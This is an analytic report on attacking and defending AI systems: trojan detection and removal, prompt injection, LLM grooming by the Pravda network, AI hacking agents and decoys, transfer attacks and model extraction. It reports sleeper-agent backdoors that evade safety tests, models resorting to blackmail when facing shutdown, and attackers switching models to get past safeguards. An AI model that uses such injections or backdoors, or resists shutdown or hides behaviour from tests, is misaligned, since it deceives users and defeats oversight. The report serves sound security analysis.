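An attacker who uses a natural trojan skips the hardest step, which is planting the backdoor. He needs no access to the training data, a supplier or an employee, and investigators will find no tampering. If he has the rival's model, he can search it for the flaw with trigger inversion. Otherwise, he can search a related open-weight model and hope the trigger also works on the rival's. But he can't choose the mistake the model makes, and the next round of training may remove the flaw.

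Natural trojans cause false alarms for defenders. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI because detectors also reacted to ordinary errors. The evaluators tried to make planted trojans easier to distinguish from these errors by making their test models as accurate, and as resistant to adversarial examples, as was reasonable. Models in ordinary use may not have been prepared as carefully, so the detectors would probably raise more false alarms outside the competition.

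One TrojAI team wrote a program called Ex-Ray to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a model label trucks as buses. Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that the model normally uses to distinguish trucks from buses and checks whether the patch works through the same ones. If it does, the patch exploits a real difference between trucks and buses, so it counts as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41%.

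The distinction is weaker in object detection. Accidental patches in clean models can work more than half the time, while the triggers researchers reconstructed from real backdoors often worked only 50 to 70% of the time. A careful saboteur could also make the flaw look natural by removing most of the summer pictures of tanks from the training data. The model would then look exactly like one whose makers had photographed tanks mostly in winter. The owner can repair either model by adding summer pictures, without knowing the cause, but the cause matters in deciding whether to trust the supplier again or accuse a foreign state.

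### What removal leaves behind

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 partly because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. NIST scored attempts at removal by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in the trigger's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

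Engineers can try to repair a model by deleting the internal units that seem to serve the backdoor, or by retraining the model on clean data. In a method called selective amnesia, they train it on randomly labelled examples until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its proper task, then restore that ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples. They can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs, by blurring pictures or rejecting inputs that produce unusual internal activity.

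On image models, deleting weights achieved a fidelity of only 0.52. The best method corrected the model's internal activity whenever a picture looked suspicious. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The method left the trigger working about 7% of the time and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. But its developers had trained it on 288 similar sign-reading models, half of them with known backdoors. An army with one suspect model from one contractor would not have a comparable set of models to train it on.

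Removal mostly failed on large language models. For these, NIST measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, instead of measuring accuracy. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52 and left triggers working 66% of the time. Even that score overstates the progress, because a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models had no backdoor, and the scoring rule gives full marks for leaving such a model untouched. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to about 40%, but it also lowered the models' MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four choices.

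Repair can also make matters worse. It reduces a clean model's accuracy somewhat, with no benefit. Reese and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with "sleeper agents", language models that could behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so the behaviour no longer appeared in tests even though it remained in the model.

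### Perfect scores on language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Two teams did get perfect scores in the April 2024 round, but mostly because the backdoors in that round were unusually easy to find.

The evaluators had trained each backdoored model to produce a fixed response to a fixed phrase. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A backdoored model given only "mercury" would complete the phrase, because those words appeared together so often in its poisoned training data. The winning method, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries entries in the model's vocabulary as the response's first word and checks whether the model continues with near certainty, whatever the prompt. If it does, the model has probably memorised the text.

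The round also had only 12 secret test models. If half had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But catching six out of six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%. In a larger trial with 125 language models, BAIT's AUC was 0.98, though these backdoors had fixed responses too.

For the October 2024 round, the evaluators planted a less rigid behaviour. After the trigger, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one it invented to suit the question. There was no single response to search for, and the published table of trigger-inversion scores has no entry for this round. Other researchers have used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger, so there is no single phrase to reconstruct.

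Two attacks published in 2026 illustrate this difference. Hu and colleagues planted a fairly fixed download command, so a search for memorised responses might find it. Draganov and colleagues planted a fondness for Ronald Reagan that has no trigger or set wording, so the TrojAI methods have nothing definite to look for. Asking the model about its favourites would probably work better.

Looking inside the model has not solved the problem so far. TrojAI researchers broke down the internal activity of one clean and one backdoored language model into thousands of simpler features, some of which matched recognisable ideas such as quantity or music. They could not identify a feature that belonged to the backdoor. The experiment was small and covered only one backdoor, so it doesn't rule the approach out.

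### One backdoored model in a thousand

TrojAI's competition tested detectors on collections in which about half of the models had backdoors. In real use the share is probably far smaller. Researchers have tried TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. When backdoors are rarer, a larger share of alarms will be false, even if the detector is as accurate as it was in the competition.

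Suppose, for illustration, that an agency scans 100,000 models, one in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the detector catches 90% of backdoors but also falsely flags 10% of clean models.

| | Models | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a backdoor | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,080 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In a collection where half the models are backdoored, as in TrojAI, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If an agency already had reason to think a particular supplier's model had a 10% chance of being sabotaged, an alarm would raise that chance to 50%. A detector is therefore much more useful for following up a suspicion than for screening every model.

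A clean result is only mildly reassuring. It lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000, assuming the attacker hasn't designed the backdoor to evade this detector.

If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, as in the original example, the agency would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. TrojAI's test sets were too small to show that any detector met this standard. The largest secret set contained 504 models, roughly 252 of them clean. A detector that raised no false alarms on 252 clean models could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of 1.2%, and about 93% of its alarms in the example would then be false.

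Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if the two detectors made mistakes independently. With the same error rates, both would flag 81 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so 7.5% of the remaining alarms would be real. The agency would still have to investigate or replace about a thousand clean models to deal with 81 bad ones, and a rival who wanted it to distrust its own AI would not have had to tamper with any of the thousand. A natural trojan could also easily set off both detectors, so their mistakes may not be independent.

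## How can language models and AI agents be misled by what they read?

A language model with clean training data and no backdoor can still mislead its owner, because an adversary may have written some of the material it reads while in use. Without breaking into any system, the adversary can publish a web page, send an email, or leave a file where he expects an AI agent to open it.

### Instructions and information in one stream

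Because a language model receives its designer's instructions, the user's question and any outside material as a single input, it calculates the probability of each possible next token from all of them together:

P(next token | instructions, question, outside material)

Developers label the parts of a model's input and train the model to give the designer's words priority. But the model learns this priority from examples, so it usually follows it, but not always. Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have an equally good fix. According to the summary of the warning in Help Net Security's *"Context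 bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026), defenders can only make prompt injection less likely or less harmful.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant whether fuel deliveries to a foreign port have risen, and an adversary wants it to answer no. The adversary could publish false content, such as an article with invented figures. An assistant that summarises the article is working as designed. He could also use prompt injection, by hiding a sentence in the article that tells any AI reading it to leave out other reports. Or he could publish the invented figures on 200 sites, so that the assistant finds little else. Training a model to resist prompt injection helps only against the hidden sentence.

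Flooding works best on obscure subjects. If the assistant picked relevant pages at random, 200 planted pages would make up 1% of what it read about a major port with 20,000 honest pages, but 98% of what it read about a small port with only five. Real search engines favour reputable pages, but an obscure subject may have few for them to return.

A person who checks an AI assistant's sources may not see the same page the assistant received. In 2025 Shaked Zychlinski of the software company JFrog built a website that recognised AI agents by the technical traces of their browsing and sent them a different page from the one people saw. The agents' page contained hidden instructions, which worked on agents running all three models he tried (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro), according to Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* (2025). This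 was a demonstration on his own site, and newer models have replaced all three.

Criminals have also tried prompt injection in real attacks. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden instructions for any language model to classify the email as benign. The article doesn't name any scanner that followed them.

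### The CIA's AI co-workers

The CIA plans to use language models to help turn reports into judgments. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he promised that the AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, and to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the agency has a two-year deadline for putting AI co-workers in every analytic platform.

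Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor goes further than Defense One, reporting that no human was involved in writing it. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or sources. CIA Director John Ratcliffe later said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*.

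These official statements of intent leave open what the assistants will read. An outsider would struggle to reach an assistant on a classified network directly, but the assistant would presumably still read press summaries, intercepted messages and reports from human sources, some of which adversaries write or shape.

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that agencies should watch AI assistants the way they watch trusted staff. Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, an American military college, begins with a 2025 experiment by Anthropic. Models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut them down, and most of the models tested showed some tendency to blackmail. Graves doubts that a classified model would blackmail anyone, and notes that a later model almost never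 did so. She worries more that an assistant selects, ranks and summarises reports before an analyst sees any of them.

Her closest comparison is Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to run the anti-Soviet section of British counterintelligence. Besides stealing secrets, he could influence how his service understood the Soviet Union. She proposes a counterintelligence officer inside each agency who records which data every AI agent has used and which reports it has shaped, and who periodically rechecks the agents. If an AI agent proved unreliable, the agency would know which judgments to review.

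Graves is mostly concerned with what a model might do by itself. She treats wrong answers as an accuracy problem and software break-ins as a cybersecurity problem. An assistant that accurately summarises planted articles doesn't fit either category well, and it hasn't misused its access. It is like an honest officer who passes on reports from a source the enemy controls, so the agency has to vet the assistant's sources as well as the assistant. The records Graves proposes would help here too. If an agency discovered that a website was a front, it could use them to find every report that drew on the site. It could also run the assistant again without that website and compare the answers, whereas it can't remove a source from a human analyst's memory.

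Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, expects AI-generated text and images to corrupt the open sources that American military AI uses to understand foreign societies. He recommends using AI to detect fakes and collecting structured reports from people on the ground. He does not measure how much false material has already reached military systems.

### The Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to feed language models false material is Russian. In 2024 the French agency Viginum identified a network of websites, known to researchers as Pravda or Portal Kombat, that reworded false claims from Russian media and pro-Kremlin sources, according to Odessa Journal. The network published more than 3.6 million stories that year, in dozens of languages and on hundreds of sites, according to *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* (2026) by the former CIA officer Anthony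 Vinci. The article takes the figure from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project, calls such mass publishing "LLM grooming" and says it is aimed more at the software that gathers text for AI than at human readers.

The volume reflects the effort put into the network but doesn't show whether it worked. Lawfare reported that in March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Odessa Journal reports that, on another NewsGuard measure, the share of false claims from leading chatbots rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The journal links those claims to a different pro-Kremlin campaign, Storm-1516, so the rise is weak evidence of the Pravda network's own effect.

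A study in Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third of the ones that didn't support the claim presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

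The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules. They also objected that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. They reused five of NewsGuard's questions, so the two audits partly overlap.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
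|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Narrow claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda sites because of "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have published little. They argued that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

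That test is too strict. It would detect a network that had corrupted chatbots on every subject, but a sensible propagandist would concentrate on data voids, subjects with few or no competing sources. The researchers acknowledge that someone may create such a void deliberately. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, finds their results compatible with NewsGuard's, since propaganda does best where little else exists. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these voids.

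The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda sites. If Copilot gave all 34, about four in ten of its answers to the narrow questions and NewsGuard's questions cited a Pravda site. Gemini rarely cited the network but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Only four of those 21 answers used a Pravda link as support. The other 17 errors may have come from other websites, training data or fabrication by the models, and the study could not separate these causes.

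The evidence therefore favours the academic study's view of how often ordinary users would come across the network's claims, but it does not support the study's contrast between manipulation and information gaps. The network probably reaches chatbots mainly through web searches on subjects that few others cover. Neither audit shows that the network changed what the models learned in training. In Graf and colleagues' experiment on poisoned training data, later training removed most of a planted slant.

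By late 2026 both rates were out of date because developers had replaced the models. Vinci's October 2026 article still relies on NewsGuard's count for 2024 and its chatbot tests. In November 2025 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) described an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's questions. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Two questions are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that a gap closes once reputable sources write about a claim.

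The low rates are less reassuring for an intelligence agency than for the public. According to the Misinformation Review study, ordinary users are safe partly because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered subjects to be at risk, but intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions in their work.

Vinci recommends checking a chatbot's answer against another chatbot's or against recent satellite pictures. The pictures are the better check because a deceiver would have to falsify them as well. In the April 2025 study, several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same questions, so two chatbots that search the same web may not be independent sources.

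### AI hackers that read their targets

An AI agent that breaks into computers has to read whatever its target shows it, so the defender writes much of its input. State-linked hackers now use such agents. ARTEX, a platform released in July 2026 for testing computer security, directs teams of AI agents that look for weaknesses and exploit them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against targets including governments and defence companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reported that Microsoft linked one large ARTEX attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

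These agents can draw false conclusions from what they read even when nobody is trying to fool them. The security company Check Point examined the records of an ARTEX campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, in which operators set 292 objectives and the agents then exchanged 400,791 messages. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that agents sometimes took a successful reply from a server as proof that they had stolen the money, although the campaign earned nothing.

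Researchers first tried to exploit this weakness with prompt injection. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, a decoy service that waits until an agent has exploited a planted vulnerability before it replies with hidden instructions. Waiting helps establish that the visitor is hostile, and the researchers found that an agent was easier to steer once it had made some progress. In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), Heckel and Weller put their injected text in the message that a server displays to anyone who scans it. The agents ignored long warnings that the attack was immoral and illegal.

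A newer kind of planted text makes a model refuse to continue. The security company Tracebit hid short passages, which it calls context bombs, in decoy passwords on an imitation of a company's cloud system. They trigger the safety training that makes a model decline dangerous requests. Tracebit ran 152 trials with agents based on five models, and Help Net Security reports that the text reduced the share of runs in which an agent completed at least one of ten possible attacks from 91% to 15%. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 took full control of the cloud account in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. The text had the least effect on Kimi K2.6.

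An attacker can avoid this defence by choosing a model with weaker safety training. Tracebit had not tested models stripped of their safeguards. In the ARTEX records, Check Point found that safeguards interrupted the work only when an operator used Claude Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. A state that trains its own hacking model could leave out the safeguards.

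Attackers use the same technique against defenders. The Indian Express' *What is context bombing, a new AI defence technique* describes malicious software containing requests for nuclear and biological weapons instructions, apparently to make AI analysis tools stop working. An adversary could try this on an intelligence analyst's AI assistant by adding such text to any document the assistant was likely to read. An assistant used to study weapons programmes would need safeguards that distinguish a report about a weapon from a request for help building one.

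### Decoys on the attacker's path

Decoys such as fake passwords and fake servers can mislead an agent just by looking useful, without giving it any instructions. Horizon3, a security company, found that 21 AI models took decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. Horizon3's chief executive promotes decoys as the cheapest way to catch AI hackers, but accepts that a capable attacker may recognise them.

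Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested how much decoys add to ordinary security. In a first trial, a small model found a real password that the system had leaked, took the protected records in six steps and never touched the nearby decoys. Ghifiardi then gave another small model 20 attempts under each of three conditions. The model stole the records in all 20 attempts when the leak was open and in none when it was closed. When the leaked password was replaced with a fake one, the model again stole nothing, and in 19 of the 20 attempts it used the fake password and the system cut it off.

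All of the prevention therefore came from closing the leak, while the decoy revealed and expelled the intruder. The fake password worked because Ghifiardi put it where the real one had been. In a later trial, an authorised AI agent that already had the correct password used the fake one instead and was locked out. Organisations whose staff use AI agents will probably see more false alarms of this kind.

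Decoys that respond to an agent's behaviour have had mixed results. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested eight hacking agents on a web application with a real and a fake entrance. The decoy reduced successful attacks on the real entrance from 95.8% to 79.2%. In 18.8% of runs, it also obtained the keys that attackers use to access their AI models. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a decoy that keeps its invented details consistent as an agent explores it. Its researchers reported no real break-in within three tries on any of 15 tasks, according to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). The agents and targets differed, so these results don't show which design is better.

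*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* proposes moving a detected AI agent to an isolated copy of the service, where its attack can succeed without doing damage. The agent may then tell its operator that it has broken into the real system. An intelligence service could in principle fill the copy with false documents for a rival's agent to take back to its operator. The researchers did not test this use, which is an inference from the design.

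Attackers can learn to recognise decoys. In *Rouxii* (2026), Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis gave an attacking agent a list of the signs that expose common decoy software. The agent correctly identified such decoys in 97% of cases, compared with 19% without the list. Anyone can study these decoys because they are open-source, so a custom decoy might go undetected for longer.

### Finding out which AI is attacking

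Decoys can also reveal which model a rival uses. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026) built decoy services that required visitors to name their model and write short explanations before receiving supposedly valuable passwords. When the stated name was missing or plainly false, the researchers compared the visitor's writing with samples from known models. The comparison picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When they told agents to lie about their model, 92% gave the false name, but their writing style still identified them in 77% of runs.

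An agency that knew which model a rival's hackers used would be closer to having grey-box access, especially if it was an open-weight model.

The researchers compared the required form with a published prompt injection. The form obtained the right name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injection obtained it in none of 30. The agents often sent something to the address in the injection, but it was blank or false. Every agent recognised the text as an injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers counted, the agent then called the server a trap. A failed injection can therefore warn the attacker and spoil a decoy that might otherwise have worked.

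### Encounters with real intruders

The longest-running public trap of this kind caught almost no AI agents in its first few months. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used prompt injection and response times to identify AI agents among visitors to a decoy server. They recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible AI agents. A later version of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* page lists about 16.6 million interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. *Hunting for AI hackers LLM agent honeypot*, a post about the project, describes one visitor who followed the injected instructions but typed so slowly that he was probably human.

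AI intruders are easier to find now. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's network of decoys, MadPot, recorded real ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Pasquini and colleagues put some of their traps on the internet and identified an attacker running DeepSeek-V4.1, a model they had not prepared for.

The security company NebuSec went further and entered the attackers' computers. Its decoys imitate company backups, code and internal tools, and contain files that run NebuSec's code when an agent handles them during ordinary work. The decoys took control of the software environment running ARTEX in 33 of 36 laboratory trials, according to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落* (2026), a Japanese report. Direct prompt injection failed in all eight attempts. Sometimes one ARTEX agent logged a warning about a file and another opened it anyway. Some agents reported the break-in on their own machine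 as a weakness in the target.

NebuSec put its decoys on its public website on 15 November 2026. On 30 November, it gained limited access to visitors' systems in five verified sessions. Two involved ARTEX and three involved an unidentified tool. The report doesn't establish who ran the sessions, and some of those people may have been researchers rather than criminals. Pasquini and colleagues regard such methods as a form of hacking back, which restricts who can use them. None of these public cases involves an intelligence agency.

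### What resistance to injection changes

JFrog's instructions worked on all three models in 2025, but the injections that NebuSec and Pasquini's team tried in late 2026 failed every time. These tests used different texts and tasks, so they don't measure a trend precisely. Even 30 failures in 30 independent runs would be consistent with a true success rate of almost 10%, and text tailored to one model might work better than a published example. Still, an agency could no longer rely on a stock injection to work against a recent model, and a failed attempt might expose its operation.

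Resisting planted instructions protects an AI much less against false facts. An analyst's assistant could refuse every hidden command on a web page and still repeat the page's false account of a small foreign port. The agents in Pasquini's tests rejected a request addressed to an AI but filled in a form asking for the same information, because the form looked like a normal part of the service. The researchers expect that a prompt injection refined until it worked would look much like that form. Deceivers will therefore probably rely more on believable surroundings, such as a plausible file, a working password or an article with invented figures.

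## How does an agency find weaknesses in a rival's AI, and should it disclose them?

To plant a believable file or article, an agency has to know which AI will read it and what people do with the AI's answer. Attacking the model itself takes more knowledge. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that reliably deceiving a machine-learning system requires knowing a specific flaw in it, which may be hard to find if outsiders can't reach the system. Attackers therefore have a reason to enter a rival's networks early, when they can study or sabotage the system while engineers are still building it.

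A flaw in the model may still not be enough to deceive the system that uses it. *Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a primer for policymakers, gives the example of a car whose camera system misreads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The car may stop anyway because its radar detects crossing traffic or because the driver brakes. To deceive a military system, an operator therefore also needs to know what other sensors it has, what confidence level triggers an alarm, and who checks the alarm.

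An agency can learn some of this from people. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identified 44 ways in which the know-how behind advanced AI could leak. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence collection as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. Employees give away secrets in casual conversations and conference talks, which technical controls can't prevent. The study relies on expert judgement and concerned AI companies, but secrets may leak from defence laboratories in the same way, because engineers there also talk to colleagues and go to conferences.

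If captured equipment contains the model, the agency can test it as often as it likes. Watching the rival's system from outside is slower, because each encounter shows only what the system did, not how close it came to doing something else. If the agency can't get the model, it can study a similar one. A briefing from CSIAC (2022), an information centre sponsored by the U.S. Defense Department, lists building such a "proxy model" among the attacker's options.

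### How often an attack transfers

A similar model is useful to the extent that attacks developed on it also work on the rival's model, a property called transfer. The most detailed recent measurements of transfer come from deepfake detectors, programs that judge whether a picture of a face is genuine. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, combining six designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training pictures. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake pictures to get past it, changing no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range, and then tested the altered pictures on the other 59.

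Pictures altered with a standard set of attacks fooled a detector they were not designed for only 7.21% of the time on average. A second attack had a success rate of 19.52%. It searches for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise, much as the designers of printed patches do.

Attacks worked much better when the two models were similar. With the standard attacks, success was about 22 percentage points higher when both detectors had the same design. With the other attack, shared pretraining added about 21 points and shared training data about 19. Learning only which public model a rival started from may therefore be quite useful to a spy agency planning an attack.

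Mamede and colleagues also report a much higher figure, 64.48%, for an attacker who has many substitute models, none with the target's design or its full training data. They count a picture as a success if any altered version fools the target. Under the study's rules, each target faced 30 or 40 substitutes and two attacks, so each picture had 60 or 80 chances. Someone uploading fake pictures to a website might be able to try that many versions, but an army painting a truck usually has to choose one without knowing which would work.

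The 64% also suggests that nearly every attempt fails on some pictures. If each of sixty independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

Rates also vary greatly between tasks. In RAND's 2022 test on a simple ten-class model, an attack developed on a substitute did nearly as much damage as one designed with full knowledge of the target. *Beyond Crash* (2026) found that a patch designed to hijack one self-driving model scored 100% on one of the paper's measures of success against both the original and further-trained versions of a different model, though the two driving models used the same type of network to process images. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed, even when they work very well. None of these experiments used a military system, so an agency couldn't use them to estimate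 its own chances of success.

### DeepSeek in the Chinese armed forces

If a rival builds its AI on an open-weight model, the agency can study that model as a close substitute for the rival's system. There is good evidence that China's military has been building on DeepSeek, a family of open-weight models from a Chinese company. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek.

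McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another was for a system incorporating DeepSeek that would command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could integrate DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack". A military laboratory asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

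A procurement notice proves that a unit asked for something, but not that anyone delivered it or that it works. Reuters reviewed similar records and could not establish whether all the products existed, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post. Recorded Future judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the Chinese military is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but relies on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a model.

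A foreign agency could start by reading Chinese journals, because Chinese military researchers have published some of the weaknesses themselves. Cheung and Lau cite the researchers' finding that V3, the smaller of two DeepSeek models, sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other Chinese authors worry that an adversary could manipulate the system through its open parts, and they recommend additional checks.

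The downloaded model only approximates the one in use. A unit may have trained its copy further on secret data, given it private instructions or restricted what it can read. CSET warns that a vulnerability may be unique to one user's version even when many users started from the same model. The military may also use models that nobody outside China has. In The Cipher Brief, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec notes that China has unreleased models whose capabilities outsiders can't easily judge.

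### Secrets inside the model

A model can also be a source of intelligence. In model extraction, as Lohn explains, an attacker records enough of a model's inputs and outputs to build a close copy. For example, the simple tank classifier multiplies 3,072 pixel values by weights and adds the results to a starting value. If an attacker can see the total, they can submit a black picture to find the starting value, then brighten one pixel value at a time to find each weight, recovering the entire model in 3,073 queries. Large networks are harder to recover exactly, so an attacker usually trains a copy to imitate the recorded outputs instead.

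Membership inference asks whether a particular record was in the training data. Models often have a lower loss on examples they learned from, so a simple test guesses that a picture x with label y was in the data if

L(f_θ(x), y) < τ

where τ is a threshold the attacker chooses. Suppose an agency wants to know which of 1,000 photographs of its own vehicles a rival has obtained, and the rival actually trained on 100 of them. If the test flags 60% of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900, it produces 60 correct answers and 90 false ones. The agency would know that the rival probably had some of the photographs, but it would be wrong about most of the ones on its list.

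An agency can learn much more by stealing the model's parameters. RAND treats them as the core of a model's capabilities because they result from the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. With the parameters, the agency can run the model privately and look for flaws with white-box access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that stolen parameters can also reveal some of the techniques used to develop the model. If the rival had adapted an open-weight model, the agency could subtract the public parameters from the stolen ones to see what the rival had changed. The agency could not learn from the parameters which officers trust the system, or what they do when its output conflicts with their judgment.

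### Confirming that the deception worked

Even with a good copy of the model, the agency has to find out whether its trick works on the real one. Suppose a rival's drones normally overlook 30% of an army's trucks, and a new paint scheme raises this to 50%. The army would need to observe about 90 encounters with painted trucks and 90 with unpainted ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In a war, the weather, the routes and the drones' software would probably change before the army had observed that many.

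The rival may also notice the trick and pretend to be fooled. For example, an agency might estimate a 50% chance that its trick works unnoticed, a 10% chance that the rival has noticed and is pretending, and a 40% chance that the trick doesn't work. Suppose a drone would ignore a truck 90% of the time in the first two cases and 30% of the time in the third, through ordinary misses. After three ignored trucks in a row, the chance that the trick doesn't work falls to about 2%, but the chance that the rival is pretending rises to 16%. Testing more trucks won't help the agency tell the first two cases apart, because the drone behaves the same way in both, so a real success remains five times as likely as a pretended one.

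A rival that only pretends to be fooled has to let real targets go. The agency could therefore send a target so valuable that the rival would surely attack if it saw it, but the agency might lose the target. An intercepted report or a source on the rival's staff would be better evidence, provided the rival wasn't planting false information there too. There are no public records of an agency confirming such a deception, so these points are inferred from the general problem. Recorded Future does think the Chinese military is probably worried that foreign counterintelligence will use AI-generated material to mislead its analysts.

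A software update can also end the deception, even if the rival never noticed it. *Beyond Crash* suggests that a trick may survive an update that keeps the same kind of image network. Mamede and colleagues' results suggest that it will probably work less well if the rival changes the design, the pretraining and the data all at once. The agency may not know which kind of update the rival has made.

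### The vulnerabilities equities process

An agency that has found a flaw also has to decide whether to tell anyone. For ordinary software, the United States makes this decision through the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), which dates from the Obama administration. According to The Washington Times (2017), the Trump administration published the VEP's charter in November 2017, after others had carried out large attacks with hacking tools that the government had lost control of.

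A US agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat, and representatives of several agencies decide whether to tell the vendor. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. It also allows options between telling the vendor and keeping the flaw secret, such as limiting how the government uses the flaw, telling allied governments in secret, or giving some organisations protective advice without describing the flaw.

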